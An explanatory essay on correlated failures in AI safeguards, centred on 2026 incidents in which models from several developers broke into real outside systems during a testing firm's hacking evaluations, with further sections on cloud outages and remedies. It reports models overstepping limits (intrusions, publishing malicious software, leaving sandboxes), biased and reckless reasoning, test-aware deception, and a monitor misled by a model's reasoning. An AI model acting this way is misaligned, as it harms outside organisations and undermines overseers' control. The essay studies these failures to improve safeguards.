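AI developers also rely on several imperfect methods to keep a model's behaviour close to what they intend. They might train it on human feedback, have another model challenge its answers, and monitor its written reasoning. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such methods fail independently or together.

Eckhardt and Lee's model applies here if we replace inputs with the kinds of model that training might produce. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that training produces a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose also that each of three methods has an 80 per cent chance of failing on such a model and a 5 per cent chance of failing on any other. Each method's overall failure rate is then 8.75 per cent.

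| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three methods, if they were independent | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same three methods, with the shared condition | 1 in 39 |
| Four such methods, with the shared condition | 1 in 49 |
| Two such methods and a permission limit that fails 10% of the time on any model | 1 in 291 |

The permission limit fails slightly more often than the method it replaces, but it makes the combination about seven times safer because the model's deception does not weaken the limit. A developer who ranked safeguards by their individual failure rates would have left the permission limit out.

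Repeating a training run may help if a method failed because of random variation in that run, but not if the error is systematic. For example, if human judges cannot recognise a certain kind of bad answer, every run will reward that answer, and other methods that rely on the same judges may reward it too.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and the real ones are much harder to estimate than the failure rates of programs. Ron and colleagues could run a million tests, but a developer may train only a few models of a new kind. A partial solution is to train many smaller models with known faults, apply every method to each, and record which methods fail on the same models. The permission limit also needs testing against capable models, because a model that searches for gaps could defeat it along with the other methods, as OpenAI's agents defeated their sandbox.

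## Correlated failures in deployed AI systems

In 2026, AI models from four competing developers broke into outside organisations' computers while taking hacking tests built by one firm, Irregular. The developers had trained their models separately but shared this supplier, and some machines in its test environment had an internet connection that nobody had intended the models to use.

### Four developers and one testing firm

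Irregular simulates company networks and asks a model to break in and retrieve hidden information. As in OpenAI's own test, developers switch off their usual safeguards against hacking, so the test environment is the main barrier between the model and everyone else.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records and found three incidents within a day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July, and Irregular alerted the other developers by the end of the month.

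| Developer | When the models acted | When the public learned of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January | 30 July, and 9 September for a fourth incident | Four Claude models broke into outside systems |
| OpenAI | Before 29 July | 4 August | A model broke into a real website |
| Meta | Before August | 6 August | Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at an unnamed company |
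| Google | May | 18 September | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |

Meta's case is the least documented. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Meta confirmed the intrusion but did not confirm a press report that the model had altered the company's internal environment. Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

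The Hugging Face attack does not belong in this set because OpenAI ran that test itself, and its agents had to break out of a sandbox, whereas the models at Irregular had an open connection. OpenAI (2026) describes the attack as separate from the incidents at Irregular, but The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the breaches it attributes to Irregular.

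Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the models were connected. Irregular sometimes allows controlled internet access to make a test realistic. It now plans to document each exercise's set-up and agree it with customers. Presumably Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about which exercises were isolated from the internet, but neither has published its assumptions. The connection was an integration failure. Neither company tested the isolation before running the exercises, which was an organisational failure.

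Irregular made another mistake when it gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Its background check had missed the site because it was little known. Models from several developers then attacked the site, and Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and argues that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario and only one involved the matching name. The open connection evidently played a part in more of the intrusions than the name did, so a better name would have prevented only some of them.

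The shared cause also makes the incidents hard to count. The OECD entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, whose description is AI-generated, lists the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one incident, while Anthropic counts four of its own. Counting them all as one is reasonable for studying causes, but would greatly understate the harm.

### Why the number of runs gives no failure rate

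Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or one in 23,500, had led to the three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent failure rate fell by a factor of 2,900, even though Anthropic had found another failure, because the later scan covered far more transcripts.

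Neither figure measures how often a model will break into real systems when it has the opportunity. Many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. The 141,006 runs are more relevant, because Anthropic thought that Claude could have reached the internet in them. But Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that it had not said which models, tests and period the runs covered. Irregular's figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, is equally hard to interpret.

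A useful rate would include only runs that had the same exercise and instructions as the incidents, a connection that was actually open, and similar progress on the legitimate task. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had failed to break into its intended target or had lost contact with it. Six harmful runs would be a rate of 3 per cent if 200 of the 141,006 runs met all these conditions, but 60 per cent if only ten did. Even then, four of the six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they provide less information than four unrelated runs would.

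Anthropic later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from the point where it had committed itself to publishing malicious software, and the model went ahead about 77 per cent of the time. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary tests, because the restarts began after the run had already gone wrong and the simulation was designed to draw out bad behaviour. Still, the true rate under such conditions could easily be thousands of times higher than one in 23,500.

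### A supplier's error or a model failure?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Irregular went further, saying that the attacks on the website with the matching name revealed nothing notable about any model because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. The site's poor protection does not explain why the models tried to break in.

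The case for blaming the configuration is nevertheless good. None of these intrusions could have happened without an internet connection, as Anthropic still accepts. The prompts also described the models' surroundings falsely, which made it more reasonable for the models to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its assessment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an operational failure and two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

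The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Its written reasoning usually described the internet as simulated. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the incident.

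Anthropic also edited the record of the run and restarted the model from just before it committed to the plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet the model still acted outside the test about 45 per cent of the time, much as before, which suggests that its mistaken belief was not the only thing allowing it to proceed.

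An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so. This partly supports the operational view, because a truthful, unmistakable warning might have prevented the worst incident. But nobody can rely on such a warning appearing during a real task.

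Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of model failure. It recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the attack was authorised and almost never checked. It did respond when told that it lacked permission. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of restarts in which the model engaged with the real site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than tampering.

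These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company also has an interest in the outcome, although it sells these models, so blaming them is inconvenient for it.

Anthropic's decision about training, an organisational cause unrelated to Irregular, probably contributed as well. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared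 with 4.1 for the released model.

### How different models behaved

| Model | How it treated the real systems | How the activity ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As real, but authorised | The target stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | As simulated | The session timed out |
| Anthropic's research model | As simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
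| Gemini | As part of the test | It stopped by itself, according to Google |

An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on an impossible task. The command for giving up was a safety feature, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from working, so the model continued with the task.

According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google did not class its case as misalignment because Gemini stopped in all three instances. But Gemini had already entered the companies' systems by then. Stopping once is also weak evidence that a model will stop reliably. When Anthropic restarted its research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Google would need similar reruns to show that Gemini did not stop by chance.

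The models in these incidents faced different exercises, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Anthropic therefore gave eight Claude models the same two sets of simulated tasks. In one set, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted area. In the other, it could not finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
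|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Under the same configuration, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 to 82 per cent across these models. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the model as well as the configuration.

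Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise. The company also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 is higher in its own figures. The models' ranking clearly depends on the task, so a developer cannot tell from one kind of test which model is safest. The models also correctly called these environments simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

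### Why nobody noticed for months

The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July report had not noticed anything either. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

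The developers and Irregular both thought the environment was sealed, so they had little reason to look for activity outside it. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. Irregular explains that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run.

Discovery was therefore also correlated. OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to alert the others. The public learned of all the cases within about seven weeks, although the earliest had happened in January. A chart of AI incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase that summer, much of it because people had started looking for them.

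AISI noticed its incident much sooner because its security monitoring, which could raise an alarm even if everyone believed the test was sealed, detected unusual data transfers. METR (2026), by contrast, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

A monitor can also adopt the mistake of the model it watches. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors, which uses Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not, because the reasoning had led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This raises some doubt about Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, since Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. The scan did find all four known incidents, but it might have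 missed one with more persuasive reasoning.

### Outages at Cloudflare and Amazon

Companies that build their own models can still depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude failed together, along with the social network X and many other sites. All of them used Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries traffic between them and their visitors.

In its post-mortem, Cloudflare traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file listing the features that Cloudflare's machine-learning bot detector used to tell bots from people. The file became too large for the software that read it, so the software crashed across the network. This was a failure of integration, not of the detector's model, and it disabled two leading chatbots whose own models were working.

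Suppose a firm uses ChatGPT and keeps Claude as a backup, and each is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. If their outages were independent, both would be down for about 13 minutes a year. One shared outage of three hours, roughly the length of the main disruption at Cloudflare, would raise this to more than 190 minutes. In the beta-factor model, such an outage belongs to the shared fraction of failures, which adding a second chatbot does not reduce.

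Some of Cloudflare's customers could not easily switch away from it. Most could not log in to its control panel, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was also down. Waymo's hotline had a similar weakness in the San Francisco power cut.

A month earlier, on 20 October, an outage at AWS had disabled the AI search engine Perplexity and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, among many other services. AWS ran several copies of a program that maintained the internet address records of a major database service, so that the failure of one copy would not matter. Two copies interfered with each other and left a record empty, so other software could no longer find the database. AWS restored the record in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other parts of its cloud, including the system that starts new virtual servers, and problems continued for most of the day.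 The outage began in a feature meant to improve reliability, as Hochstein's conjecture predicts, and a common cause then set off a cascade.

### Remedies and their costs

The Next Web argues that the real risk was the concentration of testing at Irregular. Using different suppliers is the obvious response, but it does not necessarily reduce the total number of failures. Suppose four developers each need a testing firm, and each firm has a 5 per cent chance of leaving its environment open in a given year.

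| | One shared supplier | Four separate suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four developers are affected | 5% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 5% | 18.5% |
| Average number affected per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A backup chatbot is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one, so separate suppliers are valuable. They help less with hacking tests, because each intrusion does harm whether or not another developer has one in the same month. A shared supplier can also fix a fault for everyone at once, as Irregular did. With four separate suppliers, three open connections might have gone undiscovered.

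Each extra supplier also adds an integration that can fail. A backup model may need different prompts and return answers in a different format, and a backup that a firm seldom uses may no longer work when the firm needs it. The two suppliers may also rely on the same cloud or network without the customer knowing.

Checking isolation directly is a better remedy for the failure at Irregular than another review of the documents, because it does not assume that the environment is sealed. Before a test begins, somebody who did not build the environment can try to reach an outside address from every machine in it, which takes little effort. Anthropic now asks testers with access to less restricted versions of its unreleased models to verify the configuration before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the run live. These checks take time, and Irregular usually has only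 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

Irregular has also cut off all internet access until it has a new way of containing models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That would have prevented all of these incidents, but it makes some tests less realistic. The firm argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it might underestimate what a model could help them do, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Allowing only a few approved sites would be a compromise, though someone would have to configure and check each exception.

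Anthropic also wants prompts to forbid internet access instead of claiming that there is none. This is sensible, but the effect may not last through a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Giving models a working way to give up might help more. When Anthropic let its research model give up without penalty, the model always did so within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. However, a model might also give up on tasks it could have solved, and the test would then underestimate its ability.

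Staggered releases limit how many users a fault can reach at once. If Cloudflare had tried the oversized file on 1 per cent of its machines first, the crashes would probably have revealed the problem while the rest kept working. But Cloudflare replaced the file every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of bot, and any delay would have given those bots more time. Staggered releases also run two versions side by side, which can cause mismatches, and these were among the errors Kuhn found in telephone networks.

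A staggered release does not reliably reveal rare or silent faults. If a fault causes one run in 10,000 to fail, a first stage of 1,000 runs has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure, and someone would still have to notice it.
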